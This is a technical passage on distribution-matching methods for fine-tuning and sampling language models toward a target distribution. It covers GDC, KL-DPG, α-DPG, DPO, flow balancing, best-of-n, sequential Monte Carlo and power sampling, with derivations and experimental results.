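In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the designer picks a reward and a β, and the tilted distribution follows from them. Distribution matching works in the opposite order. The designer first writes down the distribution that the model ought to have, then chooses a divergence and trains the policy to make it small. The target needs a formula only up to its normalising constant:

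p(y) = P(y)/Z

Here P(y) is a score we can compute for any output y, such as π0(y) · exp(r(y)/β), or the base probability π0(y) times a verifier's 0 or 1.

### Constraints on averages

Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) applied this idea to pretrained language models in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* and called the method Generation with Distributional Control (GDC). The user can specify pointwise constraints, which every output must satisfy (for example, containing the word "Paris"), and distributional constraints, which must hold on average across outputs (for example, that half of all biographies are about women).

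GDC's target is the distribution closest to the base model, measured by KL(q ‖ π0), among all those that meet the constraints. With only pointwise constraints, this is the filtered model. With constraints on averages, it is

p(y) = π0(y) · exp( λ₁φ₁(y) + λ₂φ₂(y) + … ) / Z

where each φ measures a feature of the text and each λ is a number that brings the feature's average to the requested value. To find the λs, Khalifa and colleagues sample a batch of texts from the base model, weight each text by the exponential, and adjust the λs until the weighted averages come out right.

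The base model for biographies, a fine-tuned GPT-2, wrote about women 7.4% of the time. Reaching 50% requires making biographies of women 12.5 times as likely relative to the others, so λ is ln 12.5, or about 2.5. The resulting target is only 0.65 nats from the base model.

This target is also a tilted distribution, with a reward of 1 for a biography of a woman and a β of 0.40. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022) write in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models with no Catastrophic Forgetting* that reward maximisation can't express such constraints, because it scores one output at a time. That is true without a KL penalty, when the optimal policy would produce only biographies of women. With a KL penalty and the right β, the optimal policy produces them exactly half the time. GDC has the advantage of computing the coefficient from the goal,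 so nobody has to guess β.

The trained models fell well short of their targets. The share of women rose to about 36%. In another test, Khalifa and colleagues asked for 40% science, 40% art, 10% business and 10% sports, and got about 20%, 32%, 10% and 12%. When they asked for only scientists, half of them women, 75% of the biographies were about scientists and 29% were about women. The target distributions meet these constraints almost exactly, so the shortfall came from training.

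### The forward KL gradient

GDC trains by minimising the forward KL from the target to the policy, which is

KL(p ‖ π) = Σ p(y) · ln p(y) − Σ p(y) · ln π(y)

Only the second sum depends on the policy, so the gradient is

∇KL(p ‖ π) = −Σ p(y) · ∇ log π(y) = −E[ (p(y)/π(y)) · ∇ log π(y) ]

where the average is over the policy's own samples. Multiplying and dividing by π(y) produces this average, which is useful because sampling from the policy is easy and sampling from the target usually isn't. The method is now known as KL-DPG, for distributional policy gradient. Its update looks like REINFORCE with the weight p(y)/π(y) in place of the reward. The weight is above 1 for outputs that the policy writes too rarely and below 1 for outputs that it writes too often.

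Suppose a verifier accepts any bakery name except "The Bakery". The base model's success rate is 0.4, and the filtered model gives "Daily Bread" 75%, "Flour Power" 22.5% and "Rye Smile" 2.5%. Partway through training, a policy answers "Daily Bread" 90% of the time. REINFORCE still reinforces that name because the verifier accepts it. KL-DPG gives it a weight of 0.75/0.90, about 0.83, which is below the baseline of 1, so the name loses probability.

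The weight requires Z, which is a sum over all outputs, but samples give an estimate of it:

Z = E[ P(y)/π(y) ]

This holds for any policy that can produce every output with a positive score, so estimates from different stages of training can go into one running average. With a verifier, Z is the base model's success rate. The estimate can be poor when the policy has narrowed. If the policy above writes "The Bakery" 5% of the time, "Flour Power" 4.5% and "Rye Smile" 0.5%, a batch of four samples has a 66% chance of containing only "Daily Bread", which gives an estimate of 0.33 instead of 0.4.

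Khalifa and colleagues draw their samples from a frozen copy of the policy, which they replace only when the current policy is closer to the target. They compared GDC with three other methods on 17 pointwise constraints: single words, word lists and classifier judgments such as "very positive". REINFORCE scored highest but wrote phrases like "performance performance performance". The penalised method of Ziegler and colleagues scored slightly higher than GDC but was less stable and less varied. In 10,000 samples for "very positive", it wrote one sentence thanking readers for supporting journalism 4,418 times and another 3,560 times.

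The exact optimum for the penalised method keeps the base model's proportions among positive texts, and GPT-2 surely doesn't write the same sentence in 44% of them. So that run didn't reach the optimum, and the comparison is evidence more about training than about objectives. GDC erred in the opposite direction, with some of its outputs still breaking the constraint after 30,000 steps.

### Why the filtered model rules out the reverse KL

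The reverse KL from any ordinary language model to the filtered model is infinite, because the language model gives some probability to wrong answers, which have zero probability under the filtered model. Dymetman points out that this divergence therefore can't be used to rank policies.

The forward KL multiplies each term by the target's probability, so wrong answers drop out of the sum. If μ is the policy's success rate, it splits into two parts:

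KL(p* ‖ π) = −ln μ + KL(p* ‖ π restricted to correct answers)

The first part measures errors, and the second measures distortion among the correct answers. They are 0.05 and 0.21 nats for the policy above, and 0.92 and 0 nats for the base model.

The forward KL penalizes errors only lightly. It is 0.69 nats for a policy that is right only half the time but keeps the correct answers in proportion, whereas it is infinite for a policy that always gives the same correct answer, "Daily Bread".

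### Other divergences

Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, extended the method to a large family of divergences. An f-divergence is the average of f(π(y)/p(y)) over the target's samples, where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. (An extra term covers outputs that the target rules out.) Go and colleagues prove that its gradient is

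∇D(π ‖ p) = E[ f′(π(y)/p(y)) · ∇ log π(y) ]

where the average is again over the policy's samples. Minus f′ therefore plays the part of a reward. They call it a pseudo-reward, because it changes as the policy does.

| Divergence | Pseudo-reward, up to a constant | Value when p(y) = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | p/π | 0 |
| Reverse KL | ln(p/π) | −∞ |
| Total variation | 0.5 if p > π, −0.5 if p < π | −0.5 |
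| Jensen–Shannon | ln(1 + p/π) − ln 2 | −0.69 |

The Jensen–Shannon divergence adds up each distribution's KL divergence from an equal mixture of the two. If the target is the tilted distribution, the reverse KL's pseudo-reward is r(y)/β − ln(π(y)/π0(y)), minus the constant ln Z. Apart from that constant, this is the modified reward of KL-penalised training divided by β, so KL-penalised training is one row of the table.

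If a network can match the target exactly, all these divergences have the same minimum. But training approaches that minimum differently depending on the divergence, and the best approximations also differ when the network can't match the target exactly. Go and colleagues compared the four divergences, mostly on a GPT-2 model with 117 million parameters. When the target was tilted toward positive sentiment with β = 0.1, training with the reverse KL produced the most positive and least varied text, and reduced only the reverse KL. Training with any of the other three reduced all four divergences.

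When the task was to include a given word, training on the forward KL worked worst, even when Go and colleagues measured success by the forward KL. They suspect that noise in the gradient is the cause. Their rarest word, "Wikileaks", appears in about eight of every million GPT-2 samples. At the start of training, a sample that contains it has a weight of 125,000 and every other sample has a weight of zero, so the estimated gradient is usually zero and occasionally very large. The Jensen–Shannon pseudo-reward grows only with the logarithm of p/π. Training with it gave a good balance of accuracy and variety in every task, and the methods ranked in the same order in models of up to 1.5 billion parameters.

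One experiment that bears on whether the reverse KL itself causes collapse used a target that the network could represent exactly. Under the reverse KL, the policy's entropy fell sharply at first, but the policy later recovered and covered the rest of the target.

### α-DPG: a dial between the two KLs

Kruszewski and colleagues use a family of divergences with a parameter α, which gives the forward KL as α approaches 0 and the reverse KL as α approaches 1. Their target is the filtered model, and the pseudo-reward is

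[ (p*(y)/π(y))^(1−α) − 1 ] / (1 − α)

In practice they drop the constant factor 1/(1 − α). The table shows the resulting weights for the bakery policy, after subtracting the average, next to those of REINFORCE with a reward of 1 for a correct name.

| Output | Filtered model | Policy | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.999 | REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Bakery | 0 | 0.05 | −1.00 | −0.93 | −0.95 | −0.95 |
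| Daily Bread | 0.75 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.02 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| Flour Power | 0.225 | 0.045 | +4.00 | +1.30 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| Rye Smile | 0.025 | 0.005 | +4.00 | +1.30 | +0.05 | +0.05 |

At α = 0, correct answers that π underweights relative to p* get most of the credit. Near α = 1, p*/π is raised to a power close to zero, which makes it about 1 for any correct answer and 0 for any wrong one, so the method becomes REINFORCE with no KL penalty. Kruszewski and colleagues also prove that the divergence splits into an error part and a distortion part for every α between 0 and 1. As α approaches 1, the error part grows without limit while the distortion part stays finite, so the divergence depends almost entirely on accuracy.

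### The Lean experiment

Kruszewski and colleagues tested α-DPG on theorem proving in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step of a proof. Variety is useful here because one valid proof is enough and the checker can reject the failures. They started from DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model already trained on human-written and synthetic proofs, and used about 10,000 solvable problems, holding back 200 for testing. They trained with each method for 200 steps, using 512 attempted proofs per step, usually four for each of 128 problems. A proof earned a reward of 1 if it passed Lean's check. After training, they sampled 256 proofs for each test problem.

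| Method | pass@1 (%) | pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 55.3 | 86.5 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 70.0 | 81.0 |
| GRPO, β = 0.1 | 60.7 | 87.0 |
| GRPO with a bonus for unlikely proofs | 67.7 | 86.0 |
| Training directly on pass@k | 55.9 | 87.5 |
| ReMax, a variant of REINFORCE | 69.5 | 84.5 |
| α-DPG, α = 0 | 61.8 | 88.0 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | 62.0 | 88.5 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.5 | 62.8 | 86.5 |
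| α-DPG, α = 0.75 | 64.8 | 86.5 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.9 | 67.0 | 86.0 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.99 | 70.6 | 82.5 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.999 | 71.7 | 81.5 |

GRPO without a penalty was far better than its base model on the first attempt, but the base model overtook it at about 16 attempts. On one problem, GRPO wrote the same proof all 16 times. Raising α increased accuracy and reduced coverage fairly smoothly. At α = 0.999, α-DPG was close to GRPO on both measures, as the theory predicts. At α = 0.25, it had the highest pass@256 of any method and still beat the base model by almost seven points on the first attempt.

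The differences in coverage are small in absolute terms. Half a percentage point is one of the 200 test problems, so α-DPG at α = 0.25 solved four more problems than the base model and three more than GRPO with a penalty. GRPO's loss of eleven problems is harder to attribute to chance. At α = 0.9, α-DPG did about as well as GRPO with a bonus for unlikely proofs. The results are better evidence that α is a useful control than that any one setting has a large advantage.

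None of the trained models came close to its target, at least on the test problems. The filtered model would always be right on any problem that the base model can ever solve. Even at β = 0.1, if the base model solves a problem 1% of the time, the tilted distribution would solve it 99.6% of the time, yet GRPO at that β reached a pass@1 of only 60.7%. Some of this gap may exist because the models never trained on the test problems. Still, the experiment shows which way each divergence pushes a policy in 200 steps, but not where the policy would end up.

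Kruszewski and colleagues note that they can't yet separate these two effects, and suggest raising α gradually during a run to see whether early variety survives. They acknowledge that their evidence comes from one task and one base model, and that α-DPG is unstable at small α unless they cap the pseudo-reward, which they did at 10. The cap alters the objective on hard problems. At α = 0, it takes effect at the start of training on any problem with a base success rate below about 9%.

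A rough estimate of Z from four samples per problem worked about as well as one computed beforehand from 128.

### Rejection-sampling fine-tuning

The simplest way to train toward the filtered model is to sample many answers from the base model, discard those the verifier rejects, and run supervised training on the rest. The surviving answers are samples from the filtered model, so supervised training, which maximises their average log probability, minimises the forward KL from the filtered model to the policy.

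Kruszewski and colleagues show that KL-DPG reduces to fine-tuning on rejection-sampled answers if all the samples come from the base model. KL-DPG has the advantage on hard problems because it samples from a policy that keeps improving. If the base model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, rejection sampling needs about a thousand samples for each training example. Rejection sampling also reuses a fixed pool of answers, which the policy may memorise.

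If each prompt gets the same number of attempts, a problem with a 90% success rate contributes ninety times as many training examples as one with a 1% success rate. The target for each prompt is still the filtered model, but easy prompts dominate the loss. Keeping the same number of correct answers per prompt fixes this.

### Direct Preference Optimization

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, aims at the tilted distribution without a separate reward model and without sampling from the policy during training. The derivation starts from the formula for the optimum, solved for the reward as in the earlier proof:

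r(y) = β · ln( p(y)/π0(y) ) + β · ln Z

In RLHF, the reward model predicts that a labeler prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). Both replies answer the same prompt, so they share the same Z, and it cancels in the subtraction. Putting the policy π in place of the optimum p gives the loss for a pair in which the labeler preferred y₁:

−ln σ( β · ln( π(y₁)/π0(y₁) ) − β · ln( π(y₂)/π0(y₂) ) )

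This is the usual loss for training a reward model, with β times the policy's log ratio as the reward. If three quarters of labelers prefer y₁, the average loss is lowest when the reward gap is ln 3. At a small β, DPO therefore exaggerates the labelers' preference, as the tilted distribution does.

DPO reaches the tilted distribution if preferences follow the assumed formula and the data covers the possible outputs well enough. Real datasets cover very few of them, and the loss depends only on the difference between the two replies' log ratios. If both replies become ten times less likely, the loss stays the same, and the lost probability goes to other outputs that may not appear in the data. When a pair has only one label, the loss keeps falling as this difference grows, so no finite difference minimizes it at any β.

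### Flow balancing

Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, treat probability as a fluid that flows from the empty text through partial outputs to complete ones. Training balances the flow so that the amount reaching each complete output is proportional to its score. For a language model, the standard loss on a sampled output is

( ln Z + ln π(y) − ln P(y) )²

where training learns Z along with the policy. The loss is zero on every output only if the policy equals the target.

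*FlowRL* (2025) applies flow balancing to reasoning models instead of reward maximisation. This should preserve less common but valid lines of reasoning. It reports an average improvement of 10.0% over GRPO and 5.1% over PPO on mathematics benchmarks, and consistently better results on code.

If the samples come from the current policy, the average gradient of flow balancing's squared loss with respect to the policy is exactly twice the gradient of the reverse KL to the target. The constant ln Z acts as a baseline and drops out. With the tilted distribution as target, flow balancing therefore pushes the policy in the same direction as KL-penalised reinforcement learning. Its gains over GRPO may come more from the choice of target and details of training than from a new objective. One difference is that the squared loss also works with samples from other sources, such as an older policy.

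*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* reports a result consistent with this analysis. On a small grid with four equally good regions, both FlowRL and GRPO concentrated on one region, while the paper's own method found all four. That method divides each reward by how often the outcome appears in the group. It also has a different target, in which probability is proportional to the reward itself, with no exponential and no base model.

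| Method | Target | Divergence from policy to target | Source of samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL with a KL penalty | Tilted distribution | Reverse KL | Policy |
| KL-DPG | Any distribution with a computable score | Forward KL | Policy, or a recent copy |
| α-DPG | Filtered model | Between forward and reverse KL | Policy |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | Filtered model | Forward KL | Base model |
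| DPO | Tilted distribution, with the reward implied by preferences | None directly; it fits the preferences | Fixed pairs of replies |
| Flow balancing | Any distribution with a computable score | Squared log gap; same gradient as reverse KL on the policy's samples | Policy or elsewhere |

### Is reinforcement learning the wrong framework?

Korbak and colleagues, in the paper that proposed the Bayesian reading, use methods like GDC to argue that reward maximisation isn't what makes RLHF work. They call their argument a double dissociation because each ingredient can occur without the other. Maximising reward without minimising a divergence from a target leads to degenerate text, whereas minimising a divergence without reinforcement learning, as GDC and ordinary supervised training do, works well. They conclude that the success of RLHF comes from minimising the divergence, and that "reinforcement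 learning" is just another way to describe this that happens to fit one case.

KL-DPG resembles reinforcement learning in that it samples from the policy and weights each sample, here by P(y)/π(y), but it doesn't maximise that weight as a reward. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues explain that the weight changes with the policy and the update ignores that change. The average weight over the policy's samples is always Z, so changing the policy cannot increase it.

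For KL-penalised training, maximising J and minimising the reverse KL to the target are the same problem, as the proof of the optimum showed. No experiment on this method alone could therefore show that only one of these descriptions explains its success, so the argument has to rely on related methods.

Ziegler and colleagues got varied gibberish when they maximised reward plus an entropy bonus. That objective also minimises a divergence, but its target distribution leaves out the base model. This suggests that minimising a divergence produces coherent text only if the target includes the base model.

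Khalifa and colleagues tested the reverse case. They used π0(y) times the constraint's value (0 or 1) as an ordinary reward, which includes the base model but is maximized by always producing the single highest-scoring text. For "very positive", the policy wrote the same fluent sentence in all 10,000 samples. The fluency comes from the base model, while training the policy to match a distribution instead of finding its peak produces varied samples.

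Reward maximisation does not always fail without a KL penalty. In the Lean experiment, GRPO with no penalty raised pass@1 from 55% to 70%, though it lost coverage. A commenter on the blog version of the argument, *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, expects almost any method to work if it raises the reward and controls how far the policy moves. For example, PPO's limit on each update could replace the KL penalty when training is short.

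Other commenters question whether losing variety is a failure. One argues that a model should usually give its best answer, and that someone who wants ten different answers should reward variety directly. On this view, staying close to web text is a shortcut. Another replies that people may never be able to give reliable feedback on qualities as hard to judge as truth, and that staying close to existing data protects against bad feedback.

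Another reply is that people disagree because they want different things from a language model. Someone who wants a store of knowledge and common-sense reasoning may value closeness to the base model for its own sake, while someone who wants an agent that acts in the world values it only as a means to an end.

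## Can the target be sampled without training?

The base model, the reward and β determine the tilted distribution, so a sampling algorithm can target it without changing the model's weights. The simplest algorithms generate many complete outputs and discard most of them, while more elaborate ones are designed to detect bad outputs before they are finished.

### Rejection sampling

With a verifier, drawing answers from the base model until one passes gives an exact sample from the filtered model. This takes 1/A draws on average, where A is the base model's success rate.

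The method extends to other rewards if we know the highest possible reward, r_max. We accept each draw with probability exp((r(y) − r_max)/β), which is the probability of O = 1 from the discussion of optimality variables. The accepted draws follow the tilted distribution exactly. Getting one accepted draw takes exp(r_max/β)/Z attempts on average. For the bakery names, that is 4.3 at β = 1 and 58 at β = 0.25.

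We usually don't know r_max for a learned reward model, and rejection sampling needs many draws when the target is rare. In *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) used a small model trained on children's stories and looked for stories to which a classifier assigned more than a 99% probability of being toxic. Rejection sampling could take hundreds of thousands of draws to find one.

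### Best-of-n

Best-of-n draws a fixed number of outputs, n, from the base model and returns the one with the highest reward. It doesn't need β or r_max, and it uses only the ranking of the rewards.

How far does this move the model? Rank all the base model's outputs by reward, and let u be the fraction that an output beats. Best-of-n multiplies the probability of that output by n · uⁿ⁻¹, so the very best outputs become n times as likely. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the outputs that best-of-n returns gives its KL divergence from the base model:

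ln n − (n − 1)/n

At n = 16, the formula gives about 1.8 nats. It is exact if no two outputs have the same reward, and an upper bound otherwise. The divergence grows so slowly with n that reaching the 10 nats Ziegler and colleagues allowed in their experiment on cheerful continuations would take about 60,000 samples.

With a verifier, best-of-n samples exactly from a tilted distribution. It returns a correct answer if at least one of the n answers is correct, and it preserves the relative probabilities among correct answers and among wrong ones. Only the success rate changes, from the base success rate A to 1 − (1 − A)ⁿ, which is pass@n. The corresponding β depends on A as well as n. At n = 16, a base rate of 10% rises to 81%, which corresponds to β = 0.27, while base rates of 1% and 50% correspond to β = 0.35 and β = 0.09.

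With other rewards, the match is usually only approximate. For the bakery names, best-of-86 comes very close to the target at β = 0.25:

| Output | Target at β = 0.25 | Best-of-86 |
|---|---|---|
| The Bakery | 0.012 | less than 0.001 |
| Daily Bread | 0.317 | 0.324 |
| Flour Power | 0.095 | 0.097 |
| Rye Smile | 0.577 | 0.579 |

In *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024), Yang, Salamatian and colleagues explain why best-of-n and KL-regularized reinforcement learning often agree. They assume that the model draws each of an output's m tokens independently and that the reward is the sum of per-token scores. They let the number of samples grow exponentially with length, as n = exp(mδ), where δ is a KL budget per token. As m grows, the expected reward of best-of-n approaches the highest that any distribution can reach within a total KL budget of mδ nats.

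Yang and colleagues then apply a general lemma. If a policy stays within the KL budget and its expected reward is within ε of the best possible, its reverse KL to the tilted distribution is at most ε/β. So any method that gets nearly the best reward for its KL must produce nearly the tilted distribution. In one small example, with ten tokens from a vocabulary of three and n ≈ 3, they found that the average mix of tokens under best-of-n was already close to the mix under the tilted distribution.

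Balasundaram and Rameshwar extend the result to models in which each token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones. They prove that the divergence between the two distributions, divided by the length of the output, goes to zero. Their rewards are still sums of local scores, though, which excludes rewards such as whether a proof is correct. The required n also quickly becomes impossibly large as outputs get longer. A budget of 0.42 nats per token requires about 22,000 samples for 24 tokens, but about 10⁴³ for 240.

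*Flexible Empowerment at Reasoning with Extended Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) describes a variant called soft best-of-n, which chooses among the n outputs by weighted random sampling instead of always taking the best. If the weights are exp(r/β), the result approaches the tilted distribution for that β as n grows. Ordinary best-of-n eventually favors high-reward outputs more strongly than that distribution does, and would return "Rye Smile" almost every time at n = 1,000. If the reward model is flawed, setting n too high causes other problems, which the section on reward hacking covers.

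### Sequential Monte Carlo

Best-of-n finishes every output, including those that went wrong in the first sentence. Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) instead writes a batch of outputs in parallel and, after each token or less often, weights each partial output by how promising it is. It then draws a new batch from the old one in proportion to the weights, so promising outputs tend to be copied and the others dropped.

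The right weight for a partial text depends on how the text is likely to end. Zhao and colleagues train a network to estimate this weight and call the estimate a "twist". The ideal twist is the average of exp(r/β) over the base model's possible completions, which equals the exponential of the soft value divided by β. Each new token multiplies the text's weight by the new twist divided by the old one.

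In the earlier exotic fruit example with β = 0.25, the ideal twist is 14.9 before the first token, 6.4 after "dragon" and 49.2 after "passion". In a batch of 100, the base model starts about 80 outputs with "dragon" and 20 with "passion". Dividing each new twist by 14.9 gives weights of 0.43 and 3.30. Resampling with these weights after the first token changes the counts to about 34 and 66, which match the target distribution before any answer is complete.

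Even with inaccurate twists, the result approaches the target as the batch grows, because the final weights use the actual reward, which corrects for earlier mistakes. Worse twists require a larger batch. One can also use the twists to change the next-token probabilities themselves, so that fewer bad texts get started. On the toxic stories, reweighting only complete outputs from the base model generally found nothing that met the threshold. SMC with learned twists eventually sampled almost exactly from the target, and putting the twists into the next-token probabilities achieved this with a batch smaller by orders of magnitude.

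### How far are trained models from the target?

SMC also makes it possible to measure how well training has worked. The identity behind the optimum can be rearranged to give

KL(π ‖ p) = ln Z − J(π)/β

Samples from a policy give an estimate of its J, which is enough to rank policies by their distance from the target. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) compares training methods this way. But determining whether the best policy is close to the target also requires ln Z.

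Zhao and colleagues bound ln Z from above and below. The weights in an SMC run give an unbiased estimate of Z, whose logarithm is too low on average by Jensen's inequality, and this gives the lower bound. For the upper bound, they place one exact sample from the target in the batch and keep it through every round of resampling, which makes the average logarithm too high. With a large enough batch, the two bounds nearly meet. The exact sample can come from rejection sampling, and exact samples also make it possible to measure the forward KL.

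The table compares three ways of approximating a target: PPO, KL-DPG, and the base model with its next-token probabilities adjusted by learned twists. Each cell gives the reverse KL, then the forward KL, in nats.

| Task | PPO | KL-DPG | Learned twists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic stories | 0.98 / 1.32 | 1.09 / 1.12 | 1.11 / 1.07 |
| One-star reviews | 1.04 / 0.87 | 0.72 / 0.57 | 0.55 / 0.47 |
| Filling in missing text | 19.4 / 14.1 | 13.3 / 4.9 | 23.9 / 8.9 |

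On the toxic stories, PPO had the lowest reverse KL and the highest forward KL, as expected from a method that minimises the reverse KL. It got fairly close to the target, but its reverse KL of 0.98 nats is still what a policy would have if it covered only 38% of the target's probability, in the right proportions.

On the other two tasks, PPO did worse than KL-DPG even on the reverse KL, the quantity PPO was minimising. Its results on the reviews varied a lot between runs. In the third task, the model had to write 15 tokens leading up to a given ending. KL-DPG had the advantage of training on exact samples from the target, but a gap of 19 nats over 15 tokens is still very large. The models were small and the texts short, but the results show that optimising the right objective doesn't guarantee reaching its optimum.

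### Power sampling

All the methods so far need a reward, but *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) uses none. It samples from a power of the base model, π0(y)^α divided by a normalising constant, with α above 1, which makes likely outputs even more likely.

Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, point out that this power distribution is a tilted distribution in which the reward is the model's own log probability, r(y) = ln π0(y):

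π0(y) · exp( ln π0(y)/β ) / Z = π0(y)^(1 + 1/β) / Z

So α = 1 + 1/β, and Karan and Du's value of α = 4 corresponds to β = 1/3. For the bakery names, α = 4 would give "The Bakery" a probability of 94%. Sharpening helps only when the likely outputs are also good.

Power sampling sharpens the distribution over complete answers, whereas lowering the temperature sharpens each next-token distribution separately. Suppose a model asked for an American state starts with "Texas" 40% of the time and "New" 60%, and follows "New" with "York", "Jersey" or "Mexico" equally often. "Texas" is the most likely complete answer, at 40%, and the others have 20% each. With α = 2, power sampling raises the probability of "Texas" to 57%. Sampling at the corresponding temperature of 1/2 lowers it to 31%, because "New" is the more likely first token. Tomihari and Sato prove that, compared with low temperature, the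 power distribution favours tokens whose continuations are more predictable.

Karan and Du sample from it with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which picks a random position in the current text, has the model rewrite everything after it, and then either keeps the new version or returns to the old one. If the base model does the rewriting and α = 4, the algorithm always keeps a version that is more likely than the old one, and keeps a version that is half as likely one time in eight. In practice, they rewrite at a low temperature and correct for it. They generate the text in blocks of 192 tokens and attempt ten rewrites per block.

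They compared the results with those from GRPO training on competition mathematics problems. MATH500 contains the same kind of problem, and HumanEval contains programming problems.

| Model and test | Base model (%) | Low temperature (%) | Power sampling (%) | GRPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
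| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

Power sampling came within four points of GRPO on mathematics without any training, and did better on programming. Its pass@k on MATH500 stayed above GRPO's for every k above 1. But the Phi comparison is weak evidence, because GRPO barely improved that model on mathematics and made it worse at programming. Lowering the temperature, which requires no extra computation, also achieves most of power sampling's improvement.

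Power sampling has worked less well on harder problems. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested it on Qwen3-4B-Base. It raised accuracy on MATH-500 only from 71.1% to 73.5%, while a model trained with GRPO reached 84.4%. The 71.1% baseline already used a fairly low sampling temperature, which left less to gain. On the AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, power sampling scored 9.6% and 13.8%, always choosing the most likely next token scored 16.7% and 13.3%, and the GRPO model scored about 23% on both.

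The sampler or its target could be at fault here. In *Sample Where You Struggle*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the sampler's slowness to picking positions uniformly, because most tokens are nearly certain and rewriting from them achieves little. The target may also be at fault, because repetitive text often has a high probability under a language model, and Zhang and colleagues found that the share of AIME answers ending in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%.

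They also found that the base model recovered about 90% of GRPO's gain when they replaced roughly 4% of its tokens with the GRPO model's choices. Using the base model's most likely token at those points helped much less. So on hard problems, the GRPO model had learned something about which tokens to choose there, and sharpening the base model doesn't reproduce it.

Tomihari and Sato show that as α increases, accuracy changes at a rate equal to the covariance between correctness and log probability under the current power distribution. Sharpening therefore improves accuracy only when likelier answers are more often correct. In a network with random weights, power sampling raised the log probability of the outputs but left accuracy at zero.

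Power sampling can hurt a majority vote even when it produces more correct answers. Suppose a model can reach the right answer by three different solutions, each with a probability of 20%, and a wrong answer by one solution with a probability of 30%. The right answer wins the vote. At α = 4, the wrong solution becomes more likely than the three correct ones combined. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (Yang, Sun and Ma, 2026) reports that power sampling lowered majority-vote accuracy in seven of nine model-test combinations, by up to 18.5 points.

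### Agentic Monte Carlo

Many of the strongest models are available only through an interface that returns text, so users can't train the weights or adjust next-token probabilities. SMC needs neither if it works with whole actions instead of tokens, as in Hwang and colleagues' Agentic Monte Carlo (AMC). They train a small open model to predict how much reward is still to come from a given state, and use its predictions to decide which of 15 parallel runs to copy and which to drop.

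The exact weights would need the soft value, but the method trains on the plain sum of future rewards because it is simpler and works about as well. The tests covered online shopping (WebShop), simulated science experiments (SciWorld) and Minecraft-style crafting (TextCraft).

| Task and model | One run | Best of 15 | AMC with 15 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, GPT-4.1-mini | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
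| WebShop, GPT-5.1 | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| SciWorld, GPT-4.1-mini | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| SciWorld, GPT-5.1 | 0.09 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| TextCraft, GPT-4.1-mini | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| TextCraft, GPT-5.1 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.79 |

Most of the improvement over one run comes from having 15 tries. AMC usually adds a little more, but on TextCraft with GPT-5.1 it did worse than best-of-15, probably because it dropped runs that would have succeeded. Each AMC score is for the best of the 15 final runs, as judged by the environment's actual reward. A single draw from the posterior would score lower, so the table measures a good search method rather than the optimal policy.

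On SciWorld, AMC with a 3-billion-parameter model overtook a GRPO-trained version of the same model when it used 25 runs.

### What sampling and training cost

Training takes a lot of compute once, and afterwards each answer takes about as much as any other answer of its length. Sampling methods need little or no compute up front but extra compute for every question. For each question, rejection sampling generates 1/A answers, best-of-n generates n, and AMC uses 15 runs. AMC also requires training a value model.

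Karan and Du estimate that power sampling generates 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary generation for answers of about 680 tokens. With a fixed block size, this factor grows in proportion to the length of the answer, so it would be much larger for long reasoning traces. Newer samplers are faster. *Power-SMC* (2026) reports similar accuracy at 7 to 40 times the speed of the original method, and the method in *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) is only about 2.5 to 3.5 times slower than ordinary generation.

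The GRPO run of Zhang and colleagues generated about 471,000 answers by the step they selected (460 steps, with 128 problems per step and eight answers per problem). Power sampling, at 8.84 times the usual compute per question, would use the equivalent of that many extra answers after about 60,000 questions. This comparison is rough and favours training because it omits the compute for weight updates, but a popular chatbot would still answer 60,000 questions very quickly.

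Sampling and training can also be combined. Tomihari and Sato used power sampling to generate answers to 500 problems, then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on those answers. With ordinary generation at a low temperature, the fine-tuned model got 72.2% on MATH500, compared with 71.4% for power sampling from the original model.

Most of these samplers need the reward for each new question, whereas training needs it only for the training problems. This is a bigger difference than the one in compute. A program can check a formal proof when the question arrives, but a mathematics verifier normally needs the known answer, which the user usually doesn't have.

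### What does the success of sampling show?

Korbak and colleagues separate choosing a target distribution from reaching it. Sampling supports this separation because rejection sampling and sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) converge on the distribution that KL-penalised training targets, without reinforcement learning of the model.

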